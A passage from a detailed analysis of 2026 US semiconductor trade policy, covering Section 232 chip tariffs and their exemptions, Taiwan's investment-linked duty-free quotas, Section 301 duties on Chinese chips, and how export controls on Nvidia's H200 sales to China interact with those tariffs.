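Trump gave Lutnick and the US Trade Representative 90 days, until 14 April 2026, to report on the negotiations. The April report covered talks with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Trump also asked Lutnick for an update by 1 July on the market for data-centre chips, so he could decide whether to change the tariff. The Commerce Department had not published that update by 27 August, according to The Next Web, though Trump had asked Lutnick only to report to him. The 180 days that Section 232 allows for talks ran out on 13 July, and the tariff did not change.

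The first detailed account of a second phase came from Politico on 27 August. Eight unnamed people familiar with the discussions said that the administration was considering duties on products made with chips, including laptops, games consoles and data-centre servers. Four of them said that Lutnick preferred to let each company import chips duty-free up to a volume linked to the production it had committed to in the United States. Tom's Hardware, summarising the report, adds that Commerce officials had privately suggested that the January exemptions might not carry over. Officials were also discussing separate rates and quotas for each country and a phase-in period, and the plan could still change substantially.

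A tariff on laptops and consoles would affect ordinary shoppers, unlike the January tariff on chips such as the H200, which most Americans never buy. It would also apply to chips that importers now bring in untaxed inside finished goods.

On 2 September Lutnick confirmed to CNBC that the administration was working on new chip tariffs and that he favoured tying relief to investment. He summarised the approach as "if you build here, you don't pay" and pointed to the administration's treatment of pharmaceuticals as the model, according to the South Korean news agency Yonhap. He called the policy "targeted", while Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* described it as a broad tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a tariff can cover many products and still exempt most large manufacturers.

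Three months later the second phase was still only a plan. As of 6 December 2026, Trump had not proclaimed a broader tariff on chips, on chipmaking equipment as a class or on products that contain chips. To impose one, he would have to sign a new proclamation changing the tariff schedule. *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026) reports that after the groundbreaking for TSMC's Arizona expansion on 4 December, he again warned companies without American factories, this time of tariffs of up to 300%, "depending on the industry".

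Trump has gone ahead with tariffs on related goods during the delay. On 6 August he signed a 15% tariff on polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make wafers and solar cells. It took effect on 4 December, and Chuang (2026) notes in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* that chip-related companies with American investments can get exemptions. On 28 October Trump signed The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). Tariffs on chips have been harder to impose, perhaps because technology companies have warned that a broad tariff would damage the country's chances of leading in AI, another of the administration's goals.

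### The Section 301 duties on Chinese chips

The United States has charged an additional duty on Chinese chips since 23 August 2018, when the first Trump administration acted on a USTR investigation into forced technology transfer. The rate began at 25% and has been 50% since January 2025. An importer therefore pays $5 in Section 301 China duty on a $10 Chinese microcontroller and none on the same part from Taiwan. Unlike the January tariff, this duty applies to chips imported as chips, whatever their performance, so it does not cover a Chinese chip inside a washing machine made in Mexico.

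A second duty resulted from an investigation that USTR opened in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The investigation centred on mature-node chips, which Chinese fabs were producing in growing numbers. A year later, the agency concluded that China's practices were unreasonable. Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* (2025) summarises the findings, which include "extraordinary control" of the industry by the Chinese government and Communist Party. USTR (2025) set the new duty at 0% from 23 December 2025. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027 to a level that the agency must announce at least 30 days earlier.

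The new duty covers 18 subheadings of the tariff schedule, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026), and will be added to the existing 50% duty. If USTR set the new duty at 25%, for example, the total duty on the $10 microcontroller would rise from $5 to $7.50.

The timing may have more to do with diplomacy than with building factories. According to JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*, these were the first new US duties on China announced since Trump concluded a trade truce with the country on 1 November 2025, and leaving the rate blank lets him adjust it as the truce nears its end. USTR can also change the schedule. The decision gives companies considering a mature-node fab in the United States little to plan around, because the tariff might be 5% or 100%, or might never take effect. Buyers at least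 have 18 months to look for suppliers outside China.

### The duties proposed in November 2026

After the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, USTR opened a third set of Section 301 cases that touch on chips, investigating excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026). Kelley Drye's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Regarding Excess Capacity in Manufacturing Sectors* (2026) lists semiconductors among the industries USTR singled out. IndustryWeek's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026) reported that on 25 November USTR proposed duties on 14 of the economies, including 20% on goods from China, and that the duties must first go through public comment.

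안 (2026), in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*, reports in South Korea's Electronic Times that the USTR notice excludes goods under Section 232 from the planned tariffs, including semiconductors, steel, cars and patented medicines. An annex also excludes IT equipment.

안 explains the exclusion by saying that chips already face a Section 232 tariff, but hardly any of them do. South Korea's chip exports are mostly memory, and the January tariff applies only to certain logic chips and articles that contain them. If USTR keeps the exclusion, ordinary memory from Samsung and SK Hynix will face neither duty. Yet one complaint in the notice on South Korea is that two Korean companies hold more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the main working memory in computers. The notice raises the possibility of duties of up to 25% on Korean products, and Lee sees it as added pressure on both companies to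 build in the United States. The tariff that Trump has yet to proclaim is a more serious threat to their chips.

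## The exemptions for uses, countries and companies

The cost of a broader tariff to Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC would depend largely on the relief that comes with it, and the Trump administration has already promised substantial relief. Only the exemption for particular uses is in force. Since January 2026, importers have owed no tariff on a covered AI processor if it is for one of several uses in the United States. For chips it does not yet tax, the administration has promised some trading partners low rates or duty-free quotas. It has also told companies that they will be spared the tariff if they build factories in the United States.

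### The exempt uses

The White House proclamation exempts seven uses. Two law firms' summaries, Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026) and Perkins Coie's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, give the definitions:

| Use in the United States | What qualifies |
| --- | --- |
| Data centres | Sites needing more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data |
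| Repairs and replacements | Work done in the United States |
| Research and development | Systematic study, or systematic use of knowledge to make useful products, services or methods |
| Startups | "Emerging growth companies" with revenue under $1 billion in the last financial year |
| Consumer products outside data centres | Gaming, personal computers, workstations, professional graphics, cars |
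| Civil industry outside data centres | Factory robots, industrial machinery |
| Public sector | Public-sector applications |

The Commerce Secretary can exempt any other use that he thinks strengthens the American technology supply chain or the country's capacity to make products that contain chips.

The data-centre exemption is for very large sites, with a threshold of 100 megawatts of electricity drawn. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 with its share of the server, networking and cooling, so 100 megawatts would run about 70,000 of them. At $30,000 each, those processors would cost $2.1 billion. An insurance company that put 500 H200s in its own server room would fall far below the threshold and be too big for the startup exemption, so it could owe $3.75 million in tariffs.

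The insurer might still avoid the tariff by classifying its work as research. The definition of research includes applying knowledge systematically to produce services or improve prototypes, which covers a lot of ordinary commercial AI development. A company that only runs a finished chatbot on its processors would have a weaker claim. Perkins Coie thinks some of the categories are so vague that importers may need more guidance from the customs agency.

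### How an importer proves the use

An importer claims an exemption by declaring the goods on the customs entry under the tariff line for the exempt use. Under the proclamation, the Commerce Secretary is to decide whether importers must file end-use certifications, in consultation with the chair of the International Trade Commission and the head of the customs agency. The Secretary must publish any change in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

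The ordinary customs rules still apply. An importer must take reasonable care over what it declares and keep its records for five years. A careless false claim can bring a penalty of up to twice the unpaid duty, and a fraudulent one up to the full value of the goods.

An end use is harder to check than a country of origin because the goods are used only after they leave the port. A distributor that imports 1,000 H200s may not know who will buy them all. Suitable evidence would be a purchase contract, a written statement from the buyer and, for a data centre, the agreement with the power company. An operator that orders processors for its own site can easily provide these, so the exemption suits large cloud companies better than resellers.

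### The data-centre exemption and its review

Hsiao's figure for imports of computer processing units, $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026, is the best available measure of the trade behind the data-centre exemption. If all of these processors had fallen within the tariff's performance bands, the exemption would have saved importers 25% of that sum, or $35.8 billion, in six months. The real saving was probably much smaller, because the bands leave out the newest processors.

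Trump wanted a review of data-centre chips by 1 July 2026, but it was still unpublished on 27 August. The Next Web reported that day that operators were planning American capacity on an assumption rather than a settled rule. Trump had not changed the exemption by 6 December. A technology trade association estimated that ending it would cost the American economy about $90 billion a year.

Commerce officials have hinted that a broader tariff could drop the exemptions altogether. The exemption for data centres works against reshoring, because it gives the largest buyers of AI processors no tariff reason to prefer American-made ones. The administration accepted this to support AI. In the proclamation, Trump wrote about using imported chips where they speed up American innovation and help build the domestic supply chain.

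### Taiwan's quotas

Taiwan has the most detailed promise on chips. On 15 January 2026, the day the tariff took effect, the two offices that stand in for embassies between Washington and Taipei signed a memorandum of understanding on investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce summarised it in a fact sheet, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. A Taiwanese company that is building new chip capacity in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties during an approved construction period. Imports above that quota are charged a reduced rate. Once the project is complete, the company may import up to 1.5 times its new American capacity duty-free.

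In return, according to the fact sheet, Taiwanese companies are to make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in chips, energy and AI, and Taiwan's government is to provide at least $250 billion of credit guarantees. The official Federal Register notice, the U.S. Department of Commerce and USTR's *Implementing Certain Tariff-Related Elements of a Trade and Security Agreement* (2026), describes the guarantees as supporting credit lines of "up to" $250 billion. Vice Premier Cheng also treats the figure as a ceiling, according to Hammond-Chambers in a consultancy's briefing, *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand*. The notice is more formal than the fact sheet, and it supports Taiwan's reading.

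Cheng told reporters that the memorandum sets no date for the $250 billion investment pledge and leaves the timing to companies, Focus Taiwan reported. Lutnick said that Washington had counted the $100 billion TSMC promised in 2025 toward that sum, according to NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal* (2026). If TSMC's commitments of $100 billion in July and another $100 billion in December 2026 also count, TSMC alone has promised more than the full $250 billion.

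None of the chip terms is in the tariff schedule yet. The Federal Register notice, dated 28 May, carried out only the memorandum's terms on car parts, wood products and aircraft components. A wider trade agreement the two sides signed on 12 February had not entered into force by then, and it has to go to Taiwan's legislature, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The law blog International Trade Insights points out that the agreement's text doesn't mention Section 232 tariffs. The chip quotas therefore rest on the memorandum alone, which the administration carries out by executive order. A future president could presumably abandon them by executive order too, perhaps before a fab started today reaches full output.

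The size of each company's quota is also undecided. In May, Cheng said Taipei was negotiating quotas and lists of exempt goods for individual companies and wanted them settled before any chip tariff began, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open* (2026). By June she hoped the tariff would come late, "the later the better", according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). *美國「232調查」 鄭麗君：無人機獲15%不疊加為全球最低* (謝, 2026) reports that on 26 November she said Taiwan had secured a zero rate within the quota and a 15% rate above it, including the ordinary duty, or less if a lower rate is available. She also listed an exemption for materials that companies need for their American investments. The Commerce fact sheet gives no figure for the rate above the quota, and in January Taiwan was still pushing for 15%.

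The two governments describe the multiplier differently. In September Economy Minister Kung put the quota at 2.5 times the amount a company invests, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SET News, whereas the fact sheet ties it to capacity. Under the fact sheet, a fab costing $22 billion and making 24,000 wafers a month would earn a quota of 60,000 wafers a month, or $7.2 billion of imports a year at a hypothetical price of $10,000 a wafer. Kung's version would allow $55 billion of imports, enough for more than seven years at that rate.

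The polysilicon tariff is an early test of the memorandum. When Trump signed the tariff in August, Taiwan's cabinet said that wafer makers with American investments could use the memorandum's duty-free quotas and exemption list, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布多晶矽232關稅 政院：台美已簽投資MOU，相關產品適用相關優惠待遇* (2026). Taiwan sells about $252 million of silicon wafers a year to the United States, mostly to chipmakers there. In late November, eight days before the tariff began, Cheng said her government was still negotiating the exemption for materials. So the memorandum doesn't provide relief automatically, and companies have to win it product by product, even after Washington has announced the tariff.

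### A quota for a fab of 100,000 wafers a month

Suppose a Taiwanese company plans an American fab that will process 100,000 wafers a month, about four times the size of TSMC's first in Arizona. These are its duty-free supplies under the fact sheet's terms, if it sells everything the fab makes to American buyers:

| Wafers a month | During construction | After completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made in the American fab | 0 | 100,000 |
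| Duty-free imports | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Total sold without duty | 250,000 | 250,000 |

The total doesn't change when the fab opens, because the 100,000 wafers made at home replace 100,000 of the duty-free imports. This is probably why the multiplier falls by exactly 1, from 2.5 to 1.5.

Suppose the company sells Americans 300,000 wafers' worth of chips a month at $10,000 a wafer, and Trump sets a 25% tariff on all chips. Without a fab, it would owe $750 million a month. With the quota, it would pay 15% on the 50,000 wafers above the limit, or $75 million. It would save $675 million a month, or about $24 billion over three years of construction. At TSMC's Arizona costs, fabs that make 100,000 wafers a month would cost roughly $90 billion, so the savings would cover about a quarter of the cost. Few companies sell that many wafers to Americans, though, and a company with smaller sales would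 save less by building the same fabs.

The quota gives a company no reason to make more than 40% of its American sales in the United States. At 40%, it can import the other 60% duty-free, since 60 is 1.5 times 40, so more American capacity saves no duty. The 40% matches Lutnick's usual target, though I have seen no official make the link. The terms don't specify whether all wafers count alike. If they all do, a company could build a fab for cheap mature-node chips and use the quota to import expensive leading-edge ones.

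Economy Minister Kung's forecast suggests the terms could be generous for Taiwan as a whole. According to Hammond-Chambers, Kung estimates that in 2030 Taiwan will have about 85% of the two countries' combined capacity for chips below 5 nanometres, and the United States 15%. If all of that American capacity belonged to Taiwanese companies and counted as new, they would receive a quota equal to 22.5% of the combined total, or about a quarter of what Taiwan makes. Together with the American output, this would let Americans buy more than a third of the combined total without paying duty.

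### South Korea, Japan and the European Union

Washington made its other promises on chips in 2025, before the chip tariff existed. They set limits on a future rate and contain no formula like Taiwan's:

| Partner | Promise on chips | Investment in the same deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union, August 2025 | At most 15%, including the ordinary duty | $600 billion expected from companies |
| Japan, September 2025 | No worse than the lowest rate for any partner | $550 billion |
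| South Korea, November 2025 | No worse than a partner with at least as much chip trade | $350 billion |
| Taiwan, January 2026 | Duty-free quotas, with a lower rate above them | $250 billion, plus credit guarantees |

South Korea's clause points to Taiwan, the obvious partner with a comparable chip trade, but it lets the United States decide which trade is comparable. Even an exact copy of Taiwan's terms might not help South Korea much. Samsung makes logic chips in Texas and sells Americans mostly Korean memory, so it would need a rule that lets capacity for one kind of chip earn a quota for another. SK Hynix has no American fab. On 27 August 2026 it broke ground in Indiana on a plant worth more than $4 billion that will package high-bandwidth memory, according to the South Korean news site Inews24. A quota based on wafer capacity would give SK Hynix nothing for that plant. A week after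 the groundbreaking, South Korea's presidential office said that no details of a new chip tariff were final, according to The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks* (2026).

The promise to give Japan the lowest rate raises a similar problem. If the lowest rate is the 15% ceiling for Europe, Japanese chips would pay 15%. If it is the zero rate that Taiwanese companies pay within their quotas, Japan could ask for zero with no quota, which Washington is unlikely to accept.

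The January tariff does not show how the country deals will work, because its 25% rate is the same for every country and few of the covered processors come from Europe or Japan. The polysilicon tariff is a better guide. Imports from Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the European Union face a total duty of 15%, while imports from other countries face 15% on top of the ordinary duty. Companies that build American polysilicon plants can also import some equipment and products free of Section 232 duties during construction, in proportion to their investment. If Trump follows that pattern for chips, the country deals will matter less than what each company builds in the United States.

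### Promises to companies

On 6 August 2025, with Apple's chief executive beside him, Trump announced a tariff of about 100% on chips and said that companies building in the United States, or firmly committed to doing so, would be exempt. He said a company that promised to build and then didn't would have to pay the accumulated duties later. Lutnick gave conditions the next day: a company would have to commit to building during Trump's term, file its plan with the Commerce Department and have an auditor oversee the work. The administration never turned these remarks into a rule or imposed the 100% tariff.

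Under a stricter idea that the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025, a chip company would have to make as many chips in the United States as its customers imported, and would pay a tariff if it did not keep that ratio over time. A company that pledged new capacity would get credit for it during construction. Under this scheme, the fab of 100,000 wafers a month would earn 100,000 duty-free wafers, compared with 250,000 and then 150,000 on Taiwan's terms. To avoid the tariff entirely, a company would have to make half of the chips it sells in the United States there, instead of the 40% required on Taiwan's later terms.

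Matching by number would also treat a chip that costs a few cents as equal to a $30,000 processor. Matching by value would fix this, but the government would need a price for every chip inside every imported phone and laptop.

The January 2026 proclamation mentions neither scheme. The tariff offset programme that Lutnick recommended would cover chipmakers and also companies investing in "certain parts" of the supply chain. As of 6 December, the government had not defined the programme.

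Existing tariffs offer two models for a chip exemption. Trump's car tariffs let manufacturers subtract 3.75% of the value of the cars they assemble in the United States from the duty on imported parts. At a 25% tariff, each $100 of American-assembled cars exempts $15 of imported parts from the duty. The same rule for chips would reward only actual production, and would be a tenth as generous as the 1.5-to-1 quota promised to Taiwan. Lutnick has said he wants to follow the other model, the pharmaceutical tariff. When Trump announced that tariff in September 2025, he exempted companies whose American plants had broken ground or were under construction. This is easy to check, but a company that has only broken ground gets the same exemption as one with a finished factory.

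### Hard cases

In the example above, the company would save $24 billion before its fab opened, so it might profit from announcing a fab that it never finishes. Trump's answer in 2025 was to collect the duty afterwards, but customs law makes that difficult. The customs agency normally has a year to settle the duty on an import and can extend that to four years. By C.C. Wei's estimate, a fab takes three to five years to reach full output, so the deadline for the earliest imports could pass before anyone knew whether the company had kept its pledge.

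The government could deal with this by requiring a bond or a contract that obliges the company to repay, or by releasing the quota in stages as construction proceeds. Taiwan's terms limit the larger quota to an "approved construction period", which gives officials some control, but the fact sheet lists no penalty for failing to finish on time. Lutnick's "if you build here, you don't pay" also leaves unclear what happens to a company that doesn't build, since Law360 reported it as covering companies that merely commit to American manufacturing.

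Chip designers that own no fabs, such as Nvidia, AMD and Apple, depend on TSMC's factories, and often they or their server makers import the chips, rather than TSMC. Taiwan's terms give the quota to the company that builds the capacity, so a designer would benefit only if TSMC could pass on part of its quota. The fact sheet doesn't cover this. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Commerce Department planned exemptions for companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, tied to TSMC's investments, so officials have at least considered such an arrangement.

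If TSMC can divide a limited quota among its customers, it will decide which of them pay the tariff. Large buyers that commit to buying wafers made in Arizona would probably come first, and a small American designer could pay a tariff that Nvidia avoids. A programme that credited designers directly for the wafers they buy from American fabs would avoid this and give them a reason to order from those fabs.

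A chip made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan would return as a Taiwanese import, because American customs rulings have generally treated packaging as the step that decides where a chip comes from. An older provision of the tariff schedule lets importers subtract the value of American parts when calculating the duty on goods assembled abroad. The Federal Register notice of May 2026 keeps provisions of that kind available for Taiwanese car parts, and a chip tariff could do the same. This would reduce the duty on an AI processor only a little, because most of the value lies in the memory, the packaging and the designer's margin. If a $30,000 processor contained $3,000 of Arizona silicon, a 25% duty would fall from $7,500 to $6,750.

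The effect on the quota could be worse. If the company in the example sent all 100,000 of its American wafers to Taiwan for packaging, and they counted as imports when they came back, they would use up two-thirds of its 150,000-wafer quota. Its total duty-free sales would fall from 250,000 wafers a month during construction to 150,000 after the fab opened, so finishing the fab would raise its tariff bill. To avoid the tariff entirely, it would have to make two-thirds of its American sales in American fabs, up from 40%. Washington could prevent this by not counting returning American wafers, or the company could package them in the United States.

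## How export controls bear on where chips are made

Trump exempted only uses within the United States from the January tariff, so the processors most certain to owe the 25% are those that pass through the country on their way to China. They take that route because of an export control.

According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), BIS eased its licensing of these processors on 13 January 2026, a day before Trump signed the tariff proclamation. Both measures took effect on 15 January. BIS had previously reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant refusal. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, the White House's two examples of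 chips subject to the tariff, are both below these limits.

### An H200's route to China

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an H200 for a Chinese customer travels like this:

1. TSMC makes the logic chip in Taiwan and packages it there with high-bandwidth memory.
2. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence. It must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that its total H200 shipments to China and Macau will stay within half of what it ships for use in the United States.
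3. Nvidia, or a company acting for it, brings the processor into the United States. No exempt use applies, so the importer owes the 25% duty.
4. An independent American laboratory checks that the processors perform as Nvidia described. It may test a sample from each batch.
5. The shipment leaves for China. Trump ruled out drawback, so the importer gets none of the duty back.

Nvidia's China-bound chips have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan because BIS applies its easier licensing policy only to exports from the United States. It still presumes denial of license applications for chips sent to China from anywhere else. *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* (Fritz 2026), an analysis for the monitoring service Global Trade Alert, attributes the detour to the laboratory test. But if testing were the only reason, Nvidia could fly a sample to America and send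 the rest straight from Taiwan.

The licensing rule and the tariff do not cover exactly the same chips. Nvidia's older H100 is under both of BIS's ceilings, but its memory is too slow for the tariff's performance bands, so Nvidia could apply to sell H100s to China and owe no duty on them. Testing chips inside a foreign trade zone might also avoid the duty.

Even on an H200, the duty may be well below 25% of what the Chinese customer pays. The duty is charged on the chip's customs value, which is normally the price the importer paid, and customs law does not add the cost of design work done in the United States. If Nvidia paid its manufacturers $10,000 for an H200 and sold it for $30,000, it would owe $2,500, about 8% of the sale price. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that when Trump announced the 25%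 payment in December 2025, he did not specify what it would be 25% of.

### Why the government charges an import duty

In August 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain weaker AI chips to China if they gave the US government 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's chip was the H20, which it had designed to comply with earlier export controls. Later that month Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia had recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter it was reporting.

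A government share of export revenue looks very much like a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court has read this ban broadly, barring taxes on export bills of lading (the shipping documents that accompany the goods) and on marine insurance for export shipments. But it has allowed general taxes, such as an income tax on a company that mostly exported. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids charging a fee "in connection with" an export licence application.

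An import duty complies better with the wording of both bans. The importer owes it when the goods enter the country, wherever they go next, and the customs agency collects it under Section 232. Fritz argues that this has the economic effect of an export tax without the legal form. He thinks presidents could use the same method for other goods, for example by requiring American laboratory tests on medicines before companies re-export them.

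The arrangement may still be illegal. Section 232 lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that charging for permission to export counts as adjusting imports. It also notes that the first version of the arrangement came four months before Lutnick reported the threat the tariff is supposed to address. No court appears to have interpreted the ban on licence fees. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the arrangement illegal and argues that companies and states can sue.

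The tariff's exemptions may be its weakest point under the Constitution. The Supreme Court has said that a general tax is allowed if the government does not levy it on goods because they are meant for export, and a tariff that spares nearly every domestic use comes close to taxing chips for that reason. The government could answer that some domestic importers do pay, such as the insurance company in the earlier example that buys 500 H200s for its own server room. Fritz expected few challenges from the chip companies, which seemed to fear retaliation. Nvidia had publicly praised the arrangement.

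Supporters can also defend the duty as a way of encouraging reshoring, because a processor made in the United States and exported to China would not owe it. Trump made a similar argument in the proclamation, and Fritz calls this purpose "secondary but real", at least for assembly and testing. For the H200, the incentive is weak. TSMC's first Arizona fab has a suitable process, but a chip sent from there to Taiwan for packaging would owe most of the duty on its return. The H200 was already more than two years old when the tariff began, and a fab started then would reach full output around the end of the decade. Its owner would be relying on sales to China that need permission from two governments.

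### What Nvidia has sold to China

Sales under the new rule began slowly and then stopped. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The US government had approved many sales by then, but the Chinese government was holding back imports to make Chinese companies less dependent on American technology.

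In August, China allowed the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 processors, had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A week later, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

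On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-family processors, which include the H200, in the quarter to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says she did not explain why or whether the halt was permanent.

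At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, which fits Reuters' report that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Those would be worth $18 billion at the same price, which does not fit the $2.4 billion, but Nvidia may not have counted them as sold. The duty on the $2.4 billion would have been at most $600 million, and probably less if Nvidia declared a customs value below its selling price.

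### Lost sales in China

The official purpose of the controls is to slow China's military and AI progress. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes them as an effort to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to produce them. It would be unfair, then, to call the controls a failure for not bringing fabs home. Even the case for relaxing them has been about American technology more broadly than where chips are made. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Kessler said that allowing H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

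The controls can still affect where companies build. For example, a chipmaker that loses Chinese customers has less money to spend on fabs. The best evidence on this comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

One study examined what happened to American companies when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. It matched 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes from three of these lists with a commercial database of suppliers and customers. This linked 92 of the listed organisations to 358 American suppliers, and in 176 cases the relationship was still active around the time of the listing. Most results compare affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but not to listed customers, from three years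 before the listing to three years after. The share price analysis covers 250 listings affecting 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

| Affected American suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
| --- | --- |
| Share price over 20 days, adjusted for market movements | down 2.5% |
| Revenue | down 8.6% |
| Cash flow | down by 20% of its average |
| Operating profit | down by 25% of its average |
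| Employees | down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | no significant change |
| Number of American customers | no significant change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all 156 suppliers together about $130 billion. Suppliers also cut ties with Chinese companies that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these companies would resell to listed ones. Banks lent the affected suppliers less, at higher rates and for shorter periods.

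The study found no reshoring, which it defined as suppliers finding new American customers to replace the Chinese ones. American customers became a larger share only because there were fewer Chinese ones. The result on capital spending is more relevant to fabs. Over three years, losing Chinese customers did not measurably reduce what suppliers invested, and the controls gave them no visible reason to invest more.

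The study is limited evidence about chipmakers, because most affected suppliers were in electronics and industrial machinery, and some presumably owned no fabs. It also measures the effect of listing particular customers, whereas the controls on AI chips since 2022 apply to all of China. In the main comparison, the economists dropped 17 of the 156 suppliers because the customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. Dropping them may make the losses look larger, although the results were similar but less precise with those suppliers included.

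*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later New York Fed study by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, finds that after new export controls, mutual fund managers sold shares in companies that export to China. That could make it harder for such companies to raise money, but the study examines investors' portfolios and does not trace any effect on factories.

Strong demand elsewhere can also make up for lost Chinese sales. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 106% from a year earlier, and its forecast for the next quarter included no revenue from sales of data-centre processors to China. Nvidia affects investment in fabs mainly through its orders to TSMC, whose American expansion has gone ahead without large H200 sales to China.

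### Tools for foreign-owned fabs in China

Export controls have a more direct effect on fabs that foreign companies own in China. Samsung makes memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes 28- and 16-nanometre logic chips in Nanjing. All of these fabs need American equipment, and Washington restricted its export to China in October 2022. At first, the three companies had standing permission to keep importing it.

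In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw this permission from Samsung and SK Hynix at the end of the year, and TSMC lost its permission at the same time. The department said it intended to license what companies needed to run their existing fabs in China, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. It then gave all three companies annual licences for 2026, after which they need further approval to bring in equipment.

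A memory fab that cannot move to newer processes becomes less competitive every year, so its owner has good reason to invest next in another country. The licences therefore discourage production in China, but they give Samsung and SK Hynix no reason to choose the United States over South Korea. Both companies are concentrating their new memory fabs in South Korea, and SK Hynix's Indiana plant will package memory made elsewhere.

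Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all accepted ten-year limits on expanding in China in return for CHIPS Act grants that help pay for their plants in the United States.

### Scarce capacity for American buyers

When TSMC's lines are full, every processor made for China may displace one for an American customer. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts had this concern about the H200, and BIS tried to address it in the licensing rule. The rule requires exporters to certify that making chips for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users.

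The foundry capacity involved is fairly small. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 60 of the H200's logic chips. If two-thirds of them work, the 600,000 processors reported in Hong Kong would have taken 15,000 wafers, less than one month's output at TSMC's first Arizona fab.

Memory is probably a bigger constraint. Each H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 600,000 would use 3.6 million stacks. BIS's diversion condition covers foundry capacity, but memory companies make these stacks in their own fabs. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global's finding that memory supply, like manufacturing and packaging capacity, has struggled to keep up with AI demand.

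Export controls that free capacity at TSMC and the memory companies help American buyers get chips, but the chips still come from Taiwan and the memory mostly from South Korea. The controls could slow reshoring slightly, since a customer who can get enough processors from Taiwan has less reason to pay extra for wafers from Arizona. Chinese orders, by contrast, give TSMC and the memory companies more reason to expand, though not necessarily in the United States.

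### China's mature-node fabs

Chinese chipmakers have found it easier to buy equipment for older processes than for new ones. When BIS restricted SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in 2020, it set a presumption of denial only for licences to export items needed exclusively to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. The broader controls of October 2022 moved the main limit for logic chips to 16 or 14 nanometres, which still left 28 nanometres and older processes relatively open. Chinese companies therefore had a strong reason to build fabs for these older processes.

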